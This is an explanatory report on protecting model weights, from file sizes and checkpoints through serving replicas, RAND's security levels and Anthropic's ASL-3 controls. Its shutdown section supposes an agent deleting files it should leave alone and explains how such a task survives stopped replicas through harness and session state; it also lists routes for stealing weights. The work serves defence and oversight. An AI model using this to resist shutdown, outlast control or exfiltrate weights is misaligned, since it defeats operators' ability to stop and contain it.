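# Protecting model weights, replacing inference servers and shutting AI models down

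## Weights, checkpoints and serving replicas

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program lays out a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the program gets good at predicting text, and later at following instructions and carrying out tasks. Every ability the model gains in training is stored in the weights. Because the weights are ordinary data, a company can save them in files, copy the files, and load them onto as many servers as it can pay for.

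Companies that run AI models have to protect the weights from theft, keep the service up when individual servers fail, and be able to turn a model off if it starts doing harm. These jobs involve different parts of the system, although in everyday speech people call any of those parts "the model" or "the AI".

### A model of 1.05 trillion parameters

How hard weights are to store, move or hide depends largely on their size, so this report uses a model of a specific size as an example. The French company Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. The model has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to technical documentation cited in Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). Mistral lists it as open-weight, which means that anyone may download the weights and run the model, and the files have been on the model-sharing site Hugging Face since 29 October, as reported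 in news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Because nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download, the example used from here on takes only its size from Large 4 and assumes that the developer keeps the weights private.

A weights file's size is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, Mistral Large 4's 1.05 trillion parameters take up 2.1 terabytes (TB). Many developers round the numbers to 8 bits for release, as Mistral did with the earlier Large 3, and that would halve this file to 1.05 TB. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, gives about 610 gigabytes (GB) for a 4-bit version. Half a byte per parameter would give only 525 GB, but the file is probably larger because such formats store scaling factors beside the rounded numbers and leave some layers at higher precision. Others have compressed the model to 233 GB, but there is no public measurement of how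 much quality this loses. So 1.05 TB is a convenient figure for the size of a usable copy, though a usable copy can be smaller.

A file from which training can continue is much bigger because it also holds the state of the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the recent corrections and one of their squares. Most large models also train in mixed precision. Most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit weights, but the optimizer updates a separate 32-bit master copy because many corrections are too small to survive 16-bit rounding. The master copy and the two averages take 4 bytes each per parameter, so the optimizer state takes 12 bytes, and the 16-bit weights bring the total to 14.

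The count goes back at least to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting training into memory. *ZeRO* adds another 2 bytes for gradients, the corrections computed at each step, but a saved file can omit them because they are out of date one step later. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *FastPersist* (2024) both give 14 bytes per parameter for the saved state. A developer could save only 12, because rounding the master copy reproduces the 16-bit weights.

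| Contents | Bytes per parameter | Size at 1.05 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 8-bit | 1 | 1.05 TB |
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 2.1 TB |
| Saved training state, without the 16-bit weights | 12 | 12.6 TB |
| Saved training state, with the 16-bit weights | 14 | 14.7 TB |
| Memory during training, with gradients | 16 | 16.8 TB |

*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports that the saved state of a trillion-parameter model took up 13.8 TB, which is consistent with the rule. The rule assumes Adam with 32-bit averages, so a developer who stores the averages at lower precision will have smaller files.

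### From the training run to a user's request

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) in its own European data centres, Exame reports. No single machine can hold 16.8 TB in GPU memory, so training software splits the weights and optimizer state into shards and spreads them over the cluster. The cluster holds at least one full copy of the weights. Some arrangements hold several, because separate groups of GPUs each use their own copy to process different batches of text. An intruder on one training machine would find only a fragment at any moment, but in one common scheme each machine fetches the layers it lacks from the others as it needs them, so the complete set passes through it at every step.

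Machines fail often in runs of this size. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, 419 of them unexpected failures, according to figures that Han and colleagues cite. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the training state. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a checkpoint holds the model, the optimizer state, the training counters and the position in the training data. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) states that a run cannot restart properly without the optimizer state. Han and colleagues' system often writes small updates to the machine's own memory and to a neighbouring machine's, and less often writes complete snapshots to remote storage. Each complete snapshot contains a full copy of the weights, or two if it has both the 16-bit and the 32-bit version. Snapshots accumulate over a long run unless someone deletes the old ones, and ten in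 our example would fill 147 TB.

After the first long phase of training on text, most developers continue with reinforcement learning. The model produces attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Lautier reports that Large 4 had three weeks of reinforcement learning between its preview and the release of its weights.

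Producing attempts is the same work as answering users, so the training cluster now also contains inference engines, which are programs that run the model without training it. Each engine has a full copy of the weights. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sends about 260 GB of weights to six engines after every step. *TENT* (2026) describes updating trillion-parameter models across hundreds of GPUs within tens of seconds. These copies need not correspond to any file, so an inventory of files would miss them. The system in the Beam report sends weights straight from the trainer's memory to the engines. In *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a serving system from the Chinese company Ant Group, a new engine copies the current weights from one that is already running, because no storage system has them yet.

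When training ends, engineers take the last checkpoint, remove the optimizer state and counters, and convert the weights to the precision they want to serve. This reduces the 14.7 TB checkpoint to a release file of 1.05 or 2.1 TB, depending on the precision. They put the file in a model store, the storage system from which servers load models. A store normally keeps full copies of each file in more than one place so that a broken disk does not destroy it.

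A replica is one running instance of the model, on one server or a group of servers, with all the weights in memory. The examples in Large 4's model card all use eight GPUs, according to news.at. At one byte per parameter, each GPU would hold about 131 GB of weights. A GPU with 141 GB of memory would have only 10 GB left for everything else, so a developer would probably choose larger GPUs or a more compressed file. Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the network (49 or 52 billion parameters, depending on the Mistral document) works on each piece of text. The whole network still has to be loaded, because the next piece may need a different part.

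If our developer runs 100 replicas on 800 GPUs, it has 100 full copies of the weights in memory, in addition to those in storage. Some replicas may receive no requests. Shi and colleagues found that Ant Group had some 4,000 GPUs assigned to rarely used services, and that about 3,000 of them were assigned to services with no real traffic, which the platform kept deployed for rollbacks and later tests. Their system puts idle instances to sleep, which frees the GPUs but keeps a copy of the weights in the server's main memory.

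A user's request reaches a proxy, which forwards it to a replica. Behind the proxy, software called an orchestrator starts, replaces and removes replicas to match the number that the operators have declared. The orchestrator in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) can start a new deployment in seconds and also manages sessions and routing. The replica that receives the request processes its text and produces output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid computing them again. The user receives the output text but not the weights. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, points out that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights.

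### Why a replica is disposable

Serving a model in this way does not change its weights. After a million conversations, a replica holds the same 1.05 trillion numbers that it loaded from the store, and so do the other 99. It also holds its own work in progress and a program that any server can start again. The program is of little use without the weights. For example, an engine in *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for reinforcement learning, does not contain the model until the weights are transferred to it. To check the transfer, the system first fills the engine with random numbers, so that any part the transfer fails to overwrite shows up as noise.

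Rebuilding a replica takes minutes or less. Shi and colleagues found that GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model running on eight GPUs, took over four minutes to start from nothing and about 4 seconds to wake from sleep. They also replayed a week of real traffic from 1,100 GPUs. If each service had been put to sleep after a minute without requests, each GPU would have woken a service about 99 times a day, so the disappearance of a replica is routine in a system built this way.

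A copy of the weights taken from that replica's memory is as valuable to a thief as the master file. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture (the layout of the program), which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief would not need the training data, the optimizer state or the months of computing used for training.

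Anyone who steals the weights from one replica has the whole model, but destroying a replica loses almost nothing. Stopping one also barely affects the service. If an operator kills one of the 100, the orchestrator starts a replacement, and the proxy sends requests to the other 99 in the meantime.

### What "shutting down the AI" can mean

Many of the systems that people now worry about are agents. An agent is a model plus a harness, which is a program that passes the model's output to tools (such as a command line, a browser or an email account), stores notes for the model, and repeatedly calls it with the results. The harness may run on the developer's servers or on a customer's laptop. Each call to the model goes to whichever replica is free.

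Suppose an agent starts deleting files it should leave alone, and someone orders the AI shut down. Killing the replica that handled the agent's last call delays the agent by a few seconds, until the harness retries and reaches another replica. Killing all 100 replicas stops the agent, unless someone has set up the harness to fall back on another company's model, but it also stops every other customer's work. The weights remain in storage, and the service can be back in minutes.

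Stopping the harness is more precise. The agent loses access to its tools, so it can't delete anything else, and other customers aren't affected. This requires access to the machine where the harness runs, which the model's developer may not have.

The task can outlast all of these measures because its session state (the conversation so far, the cached computation and the agent's notes) is separate from both the replica and the weights. Shi and colleagues' system can pause a request partway through an answer, save its cache to main memory and resume it after the instance wakes. If the cache is gone, the system can resubmit the original text with the output so far and continue from there. In *Miles v0.1*, a run can update the weights while a request is in progress, either leaving the request in place or rolling it back and resuming it on the new weights. An agent's notes on disk are more durable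 still, so someone who stops the harness but keeps the notes can start the same task again a week later, on another model if necessary.

Deleting the release file from the model store would not interrupt the agent, because the running replicas already have the weights in memory. The deletion would matter only at the next restart, and only if no checkpoint, backup or sleeping instance still held a copy.

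## Deciding what must be protected and what can be rebuilt

An asset in an AI system can need strong protection against one threat and almost none against another, so ranking assets from most to least important doesn't work well. A replica, for example, must be guarded against theft, but it hardly matters if one is destroyed. The log of a security incident has little value to most thieves, but nobody can recreate it if it is lost.

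### Four questions for each asset

The inventory starts with a list of copies, including those that exist only in memory and any at cloud providers, outside testers and customers with private deployments. Beside each copy, the team notes where it is and who can read, change or delete it. Then the team asks four questions about each kind of asset:

- **Loss:** what happens if every copy disappears?
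- **Theft:** what happens if an outsider gets one copy?
- **Alteration:** what happens if a copy changes and nobody notices?
- **Survival:** what happens if a copy still exists after the developer meant to get rid of it?

Data security is usually concerned with loss, theft and alteration, which are failures of availability, confidentiality and integrity. Leftover copies matter more for models than for most data, because anyone with a copy of the weights and enough GPUs can start the model again.

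Answers are most useful when given in days, dollars or specific harms, because "74 days on 3,800 GPUs" helps people decide how many backups to pay for and "high impact" doesn't. The table gives short answers for a private model like our example.

| Asset | Loss of every copy | Theft of one copy | Unnoticed alteration | Unwanted survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Months of retraining | Thief has the model for good | Every replica that loads the copy misbehaves | Someone can run the model again |
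| Intermediate checkpoints | Training restarts from the beginning | Late ones are nearly as good as the final weights and may lack safety training | Training continues from a damaged state | Someone can run the model or finish training it |
| Optimizer state | Training can't resume properly, but serving continues | Thief has the model, if the state includes the master copy | Training resumes badly | Someone can continue the run |
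| Derivatives | Hours to weeks of work, if the parent model still exists | Thief has most of the parent's abilities | Users of that version get bad output | Most of the parent's abilities stay in use |
| Training data and code | No close repeat of the run | A rival learns the methods | Later models have hidden flaws | Someone can train a similar model |
| Signing keys | New keys and new signatures for every file | Thief can pass off altered weights as genuine | Signatures fail and loading stops | Withdrawn files may still pass the check |
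| Decryption keys | The encrypted weights become useless | Thief who also has the encrypted file has the model | Same as loss | Someone can still open files that the developer thought unreadable |
| Replicas | Minutes of rebuilding | Thief has the model | Bad output until replacement | The model keeps answering after a shutdown |
| Session state | Users and agents start over | Private conversations leak, sometimes with passwords | An agent acts on false notes | A stopped task can resume |
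| Logs | Nobody can reconstruct an incident | Private data leaks | An intruder's traces vanish | The developer holds private data for too long |

The keys need at least as much care as the weights. A typical decryption key is only 32 bytes long, so a thief can carry it out through channels far too narrow for the weights. If every copy of the key is lost, 2.1 TB of encrypted weights become useless. A signing key lets servers detect altered weights. The developer uses it to sign a short fingerprint of the weights file, and servers check the signature before loading the file. A thief with the signing key can change the weights and produce a signature that passes this check.

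*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found that a developer's training techniques are spread over code, documents, messages and employees' memories. This makes them hard to lose, since a fire is unlikely to destroy all of these, but easy to steal, since an employee can give a technique away in a short conversation. The study lists 44 ways outsiders could obtain such techniques. Weights are easier to guard because a developer can gather them in a few places, although someone who gets the weights may be able to work out some of the techniques from them.

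Model weights can be altered without an attacker. GPUs occasionally return wrong results without reporting an error, a fault called silent data corruption. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that one machine's wrong correction can enter the update that every machine applies. In one case the team needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines, and Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only about 70% of such faults. A checkpoint saved after an undetected error can look normal and still contain wrong numbers.

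### What it takes to train the weights again

Retraining requires computing time, data, code and people who know how the original run went. Computing time is the easiest to price. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that xAI used 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs to train Grok 4, its 2025 model, at a cost of about $490 million. Epoch got the same cost whether it used rental prices or the price of hardware and electricity. On 100,000 H100s, the run would take 103 days without interruptions. The number of GPU-hours is uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague.

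Our example would cost much less. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per GPU-hour × share of the peak achieved) × price per GPU-hour

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. If our model has 50 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training took 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100-class GPU can do 989 trillion operations a second, and large runs might achieve a quarter of that. The run would then take 6.7 million GPU-hours, or 74 days on 3,800 GPUs, and cost about $13 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu's ranges for price and efficiency would put the cost between $7 million and $34 million. Reinforcement learning would add to this.

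These estimates assume that the developer still knows how to train the model. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax, over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A developer who loses the weights but keeps the training recipe pays only for the final run. Losing the recipe as well could make the cost several times higher, though probably less than the tenfold increase that OpenAI's share suggests, because some of that research served other models.

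Replacing an old model gets cheaper every year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, so our $13 million run would cost about $9 million a year later. Better training methods also reduce the computation needed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that the computation required for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If both trends hold, an equally good model would cost roughly a quarter as much after a year. But the cost of training the most advanced models rises 3.5-fold a year, so a developer's newest weights are usually the most expensive to replace.

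For the largest developers, finding free GPUs to repeat a training run may be harder than finding the money. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so a run as expensive as Grok 4's would take about 5% of one quarter's spending. But customer demand exceeds Anthropic's available computing, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A repeat run would therefore take GPUs from customers or from the next model.

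The data and code can be harder to replace than the computing. Websites change and licences expire, so a developer who didn't save the training text can't collect exactly the same text again. Engineers also change the recipe during a run. Wan and colleagues describe a 1,000-GPU job that consisted of 28 separate runs in ten days, partly because engineers kept adjusting the algorithm and training strategy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta raised the share of non-English and mathematical text partway through training, added more recent web pages and reduced the share of material that turned out to be poor. Meta then ran six rounds of further training, each with new human ratings and text generated by the latest models. Repeating Meta's training would require a record of every change and a saved copy of the data from every round.

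Even with complete records, a second run would give different weights. A developer can save the random seeds that set the starting weights and the order of the data, but GPUs round their results, and the rounding changes when they add the same numbers in a different order. These small differences grow over many thousands of steps. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of 50 training runs of small language models, found training largely stable, but notes that repeated runs with the same hardware, code, data and settings can still perform very differently.

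The average difference between training runs is usually small. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained five 300-million-parameter models with different random starting weights and data orders. The models' final loss, a measure of prediction error, had a standard deviation of only 0.008. The standard deviation was nearly as large when they varied only the starting weights or only the data order.

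Models with similar average loss can still disagree about particular words. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words than on rare words and words that carry content. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, but the smaller ones did not. Rerunning a large model's training would therefore probably produce a model that is about as capable as the original but answers some questions differently. The developer would have to repeat the safety tests, because the earlier ones were run on weights that no longer exist.

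### How many copies to keep

Backups protect against loss but give thieves more targets. Suppose that in a given year each copy has a probability p of being destroyed and a probability q of being stolen, independently of the other copies. With n copies, the chance of losing all of them is pⁿ, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table uses made-up values of p = 1% and q = 0.1%.

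| Copies | Chance of losing all | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 0.3% |
| 103 (three stored, 100 replicas) | practically zero | 9.8% |
| 2,000 | practically zero | 86% |

Each additional backup reduces the risk of loss by much less than the one before, but adds about the same risk of theft. The second copy lowers the chance of total loss by 0.99 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by 0.1 points. The third lowers the chance of loss by only another 0.0099 points and raises the chance of theft by the same 0.1. With these numbers, a third copy makes sense only if losing the weights would be at least ten times as bad as having them stolen. That would be hard to argue in our example, since the developer could retrain the model for perhaps $13 million but could never undo a theft.

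Real losses are not independent. An administrator might delete the master file by mistake, and the backup software might then repeat the deletion on every backup. All three copies might be in the same building or depend on the same decryption key. If there is a 0.01% chance each year that one event destroys all three, the total chance of loss is about 1 in 9,900 instead of one in a million. A fourth copy exposed to the same event would barely reduce that chance. Wan and colleagues plan for the failure of a single network switch, which can take out 32 machines at once. Their system can also remove a group of machines together, so it stores each backup outside the group that contains the original.

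Thefts aren't independent either, so the 86% figure is too high for most fleets. The 2,000 replicas probably run the same software under the same administrators, so a method of breaking into one may work on all of them. In the extreme case where a thief can get into either all of them or none, the chance of at least one theft is 0.1%, the same as for a single replica. The true figure lies between 0.1% and 86%, and nobody has published data that would narrow it down.

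The formula also assumes that every copy is equally well guarded. If the developer keeps three copies that each have a 0.1% chance of being stolen, and lends a fourth to a contractor where the chance is 5%, the total risk is 5.3%, nearly all of it from the contractor. So the number of separate ways to reach the weights probably matters more than the number of copies.

A developer can therefore reasonably keep several copies of the weights inside one well-guarded storage system. They protect against broken disks and add little risk of theft, because a thief who can reach one copy can probably reach the others. One more copy should be kept at another site with different administrators, so that a single mistake or fire can't destroy everything. That copy gives thieves another way in, which is a reason to keep only one off-site.

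Encryption makes this conflict much less severe for stored copies, because a thief then needs the key as well as the file. The developer can split the key into five parts, any three of which can rebuild it, and give them to different people. If each part has the same p and q, and we again assume independence, the chance of losing the key is about 1 in 100,000 and the chance of its theft is about 1 in 100 million. Splitting the key doesn't protect replicas in this way, because they need readable weights in memory to run.

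### How often to save during training

During training, the newest weights exist only in the cluster's memory until the next checkpoint is saved. Saving each checkpoint takes time, but a failure destroys more work when checkpoints are further apart.

Let S be the time for which a save pauses training, T the interval between saves and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction S/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which adds T/(2M). The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, and this gives the Young-Daly rule:

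T = √(2 × S × M)

Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs in 2024 is the usual example of how often large training runs are interrupted. Meta's paper reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours (186 minutes) on average, and attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. If a save took one minute, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Saving and lost work would then use just over 10% of the time. Since Meta reports that more than 90% of the time went to useful training, its saves presumably paused training for less than a minute.

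Wan and colleagues quote a shorter interval of 2.78 hours between hardware failures for the same run. That figure is 1,296 hours divided by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones. Planned stops shouldn't be counted, because engineers can save a checkpoint just before them.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports newer measurements from a smaller cluster, where 60 servers with eight GPUs each trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, in late 2025. Training ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, or once every 56 hours. Each save took about 18 seconds in the main phase, for which the rule gives an interval of 45 minutes. The team saved every 133.5 minutes instead, and Lablup estimates that saving and lost work took up 2.2% of the time. At the best interval, they would have taken up about 1.3%.

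The Young-Daly rule assumes that failures happen at random, which doesn't quite fit Lablup's data. Operators ended some runs themselves shortly after a checkpoint, so those runs lost little work. The rule also leaves out restart time because it is the same for any checkpoint interval, but restarts can still take up a significant share of the time. Loading took 33 minutes on average at Lablup, which used up about another 1% of the time. With a failure every 3.1 hours, the same delay would use up 18%.

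The best source for M is the developer's own record of recent failures, because M can't be worked out from the number of GPUs alone. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job and 2.7 hours for Llama 3, which used sixteen times as many GPUs but failed only about three times as often. Of Wan and colleagues' two jobs on 9,600 GPUs, one had 175 incidents in three months, or about one every 12 hours, and the other had 125 in one month, or about one every 6 hours. These counts include 20 and 31 restarts, respectively, for changes to the code or data.

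On the largest clusters, a one-minute pause for each checkpoint is too long. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes. The rule would then put checkpoints less than 8 minutes apart, and about a quarter of the computing would be wasted. Writing our example's 14.7 TB checkpoint in a minute would also require 245 GB a second, which is almost the maximum of Lablup's storage system. In practice, that system averaged 40 GB a second during saves, and at that rate the checkpoint would take about six minutes.

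ByteDance avoids this much as Han and colleagues' system does, by keeping frequent copies in the machines' own memory. In Wan and colleagues' tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, saving paused training for at most 0.04 seconds, so the system could save after every training step and lose less than 0.9% of its speed. A power cut would still erase all the copies in memory, so a developer also needs complete snapshots in permanent storage. For those snapshots, M is the mean time between failures that the copies in memory can't repair, which should be much longer.

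### Which old checkpoints to keep

In our example, saving a complete snapshot every 19 minutes would produce 75 checkpoints a day, totaling 1.1 petabytes (1,100 TB). Lablup saved checkpoints less often, but its 523 saves of about 1.3 TB each were still the main reason why the data in storage grew from 450 to 963 TB in 55 days.

The developer should always keep the last two or three complete snapshots, because a failure during a save can ruin the newest one. It should also keep some older snapshots in case silent corruption or a bug has damaged all the recent ones. Keeping one a day for two weeks would be reasonable, or for longer if the team's checks tend to find problems late.

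Checkpoints from the end of each stage of training are worth keeping for longer, since engineers go back to them to redo a later stage. Meta started each round of Llama 3's later training from a pre-trained checkpoint. It also made the final pre-trained model by averaging several checkpoints from the last phase, so it had to keep those until then. In our example, keeping three recent snapshots, fourteen daily ones and four from the ends of stages would take 309 TB.

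The developer can delete the other checkpoints as training proceeds. Researchers may want to keep more of them, and the *PolyPythias* project published about 7,000 so that others could study how models learn. Those models were small and public, so theft was not a concern. For a private model, research checkpoints take up less space without the optimizer state, but a thief could still run the model from them.

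Once the final model has passed its tests and no further training is planned, the developer can also delete most of the remaining checkpoints, subject to any promise to preserve the model. Checkpoints from before safety training deserve particular attention because they may have most of the final model's abilities without its training to refuse dangerous requests, and people carrying out a later shutdown order could easily miss them if they aren't in the inventory.

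## Protecting the stored weights from theft

Once a developer knows where its weights are, it has to decide which attackers it wants to stop from stealing them, because strong protection costs money and slows research, and no known protection stops every attacker.

The usual scale for rating how well weights are protected from theft comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of them from national security agencies, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system, for example by finding a less guarded copy. Three more are eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks; breaking into buildings; and tampering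 with suppliers' products. The eighth is bribing, blackmailing or planting employees. The ninth covers attacks specific to AI, such as training a second model to imitate the first one's answers, which requires no access to the weight files.

Blocking one kind of attack does little to stop the others. Suppose an attacker has three independent routes to the weights, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the developer closes one route completely, the chance is still 51%.

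### What attackers can do with more resources

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The experts estimated how likely each class would be to succeed with each of the 38 attack vectors. The table gives their estimates for three vectors.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Tricking an employee | Finding a less guarded copy | Getting a spy hired |
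|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 40–60% | 20–40% | Up to 20% |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | 60–80% | 20–40% | Up to 20% |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Over 80% | 40–60% | Up to 20% |
| 4. Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Over 80% | Over 80% | 40–60% |
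| 5. Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Insiders have much less money and skill than a crime syndicate, but they are in class 3 because they already have access. RAND's example is a senior member of the research team.

Even an amateur has about a 50% chance of tricking an employee, so every developer needs defences against that. Only states have a good chance of getting a spy hired, so a developer that isn't worried about states can spend less on vetting. By the scores in RAND's table, nine of the 38 attack vectors are feasible for states but not for the three weaker classes of attacker (eight, according to RAND's text). They include armed break-ins and reading secrets from the signals equipment gives off.

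Each of these percentages is the chance that one step of an attack works against an average technology company with only basic security. They aren't the chance of stealing the weights, because a theft usually takes several steps. If three independent steps each have a 70% chance of working, all three will work 34% of the time. But attackers can try again, and RAND believes that the top cyber powers can run class 4 operations more than 100 times a year.

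The percentages are also expert opinions from 2024. The experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers but much less about state attackers. RAND warned that social engineering (tricking people), password cracking and the AI-specific attacks could change very quickly.

### What each security level adds

Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number and includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table lists the main measures each level adds to protect the weights themselves. RAND also lists many measures for laptops, offices and staff.

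| Level | Main additions for the weights |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Encryption where practical, restricted access, an access log |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, monitoring of copies, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Central storage on dedicated machines, narrow software interfaces, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware that protects weights in use, hardware limits on outgoing data |
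| SL5 | A completely isolated network for storage, mathematically verified hardware, supervision of everyone who enters |

At SL2, the developer gathers its copies of the weights into a few systems it can monitor. In our example, that would include the 21 checkpoints as well as the release file, so a researcher couldn't keep an old checkpoint on a workstation. RAND considers this a prerequisite for many of the later measures. For example, a developer can't put a narrow interface in front of a copy it has lost track of.

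The narrow interfaces at SL3 let staff use the weights without being able to copy them. For example, a researcher who wants to test the model on 10,000 questions could send them to a trusted service. The service would load the weights on a machine that the researcher can't log in to, run the test and send back the answers. This works well for routine jobs, but less well for a researcher who wants to run new code directly on the weights, because that code could also copy them. RAND therefore recommends that any code with access to the weights offer only simple operations and use as little outside software as possible.

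The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces make the disagreement less important because they let more people use the model without being able to copy its weights.

At SL4, developers can no longer trust ordinary software to protect the weights. State agencies may hold many zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about), so RAND recommends putting the most important restrictions into hardware. It also recommends four independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and eight at SL5, so that one unknown flaw doesn't expose the weights.

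Under SL5, staff couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. They also couldn't have a backup method for recovering lost encryption keys, because a thief could use it too. The developer would have to accept a higher risk of losing access to the weights in exchange for a lower risk of theft. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies.

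It is uncertain whether the upper levels would work as intended. Some experts thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

### Choosing a level for a particular model

RAND doesn't tell developers which models need which level, but one way to decide is to consider what a thief would gain. Our example cost about $13 million to train, and a class 3 operation costs up to $1 million, so a criminal group or an unscrupulous competitor could profit from stealing it. That is a good reason to aim for SL3. The case for SL4 depends on whether a state would want this model. Anyone can download Mistral Large 4, which is the same size, so a state would gain little from stealing our model unless ours was clearly better.

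This comparison of costs is less reliable for states than for criminals. A state uses the same tools and networks for many operations, so one more theft costs it far less than building them would. The comparison also leaves out harm to other people. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer should protect it from attackers who could cause that harm, even if the model was cheap to train.

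The security level has to apply everywhere the weights are. RAND considered five settings: training, research, the company's own use of the model, the public service, and servers run by another organisation. If a developer keeps its weights in SL3 storage but also on an SL1 research cluster, they have only SL1 protection, because a thief can take them from the cluster.

RAND generally recommends reaching one security level before spending heavily on the next. A developer that expects to need SL4 within a few years should still start some of the work for it early, because changes to data centres can take years.

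### The controls that Anthropic announced in May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company guards its model weights. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 standard together with Claude Opus 4. It reserved the standard for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was that capable, though it hadn't determined that it was. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters that block requests for such help.

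Anthropic reported using more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and three others restrict who and what can access the weights.

**Two-party control** requires any employee who needs access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. These requirements make it much harder to steal the weights with one stolen account, and they obstruct a single dishonest employee. They don't stop two people who work together, and the approval step only helps if the second person actually checks the request.

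**Change management** protects the code that handles the weights. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change, and a named team responsible for each critical part. These rules make it harder for an attacker or an employee to secretly add a few lines that send the weights elsewhere. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but reviewers have to be sure that Claude doesn't miss a malicious change that looks routine.

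**Allowlisting** means employees' computers run only approved programs. If an employee opens an infected attachment, the malicious program inside it won't start. Anthropic claims only that this blocks less sophisticated malware, since a skilled attacker can misuse a program that is already on the list. Allowlisting also covers only the devices the company manages. According to RAND, the breach of LastPass, a password manager company, began with media software on an employee's personal computer. The software had a flaw for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

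Most of what the public knows about these controls comes from Anthropic. Outside auditors reviewed the initial design and suggested important improvements. In May 2025 the company was still working to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses, which an attacker could exploit.

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, most of its own employees and untargeted attacks by states. It left out three kinds of attacker:

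- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically
- about ten other groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders with access to systems that process the weights, or with the right to request it

Anthropic left out the states and the ten groups because it reasoned that the model wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. ASL-3 also excludes sophisticated insiders, which makes it weaker than RAND's SL3 in one important respect. RAND's class 3 includes a senior researcher who decides to steal the weights, but such a person would usually be out of scope under Anthropic's definition.

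### Are a cloud provider's staff in scope?

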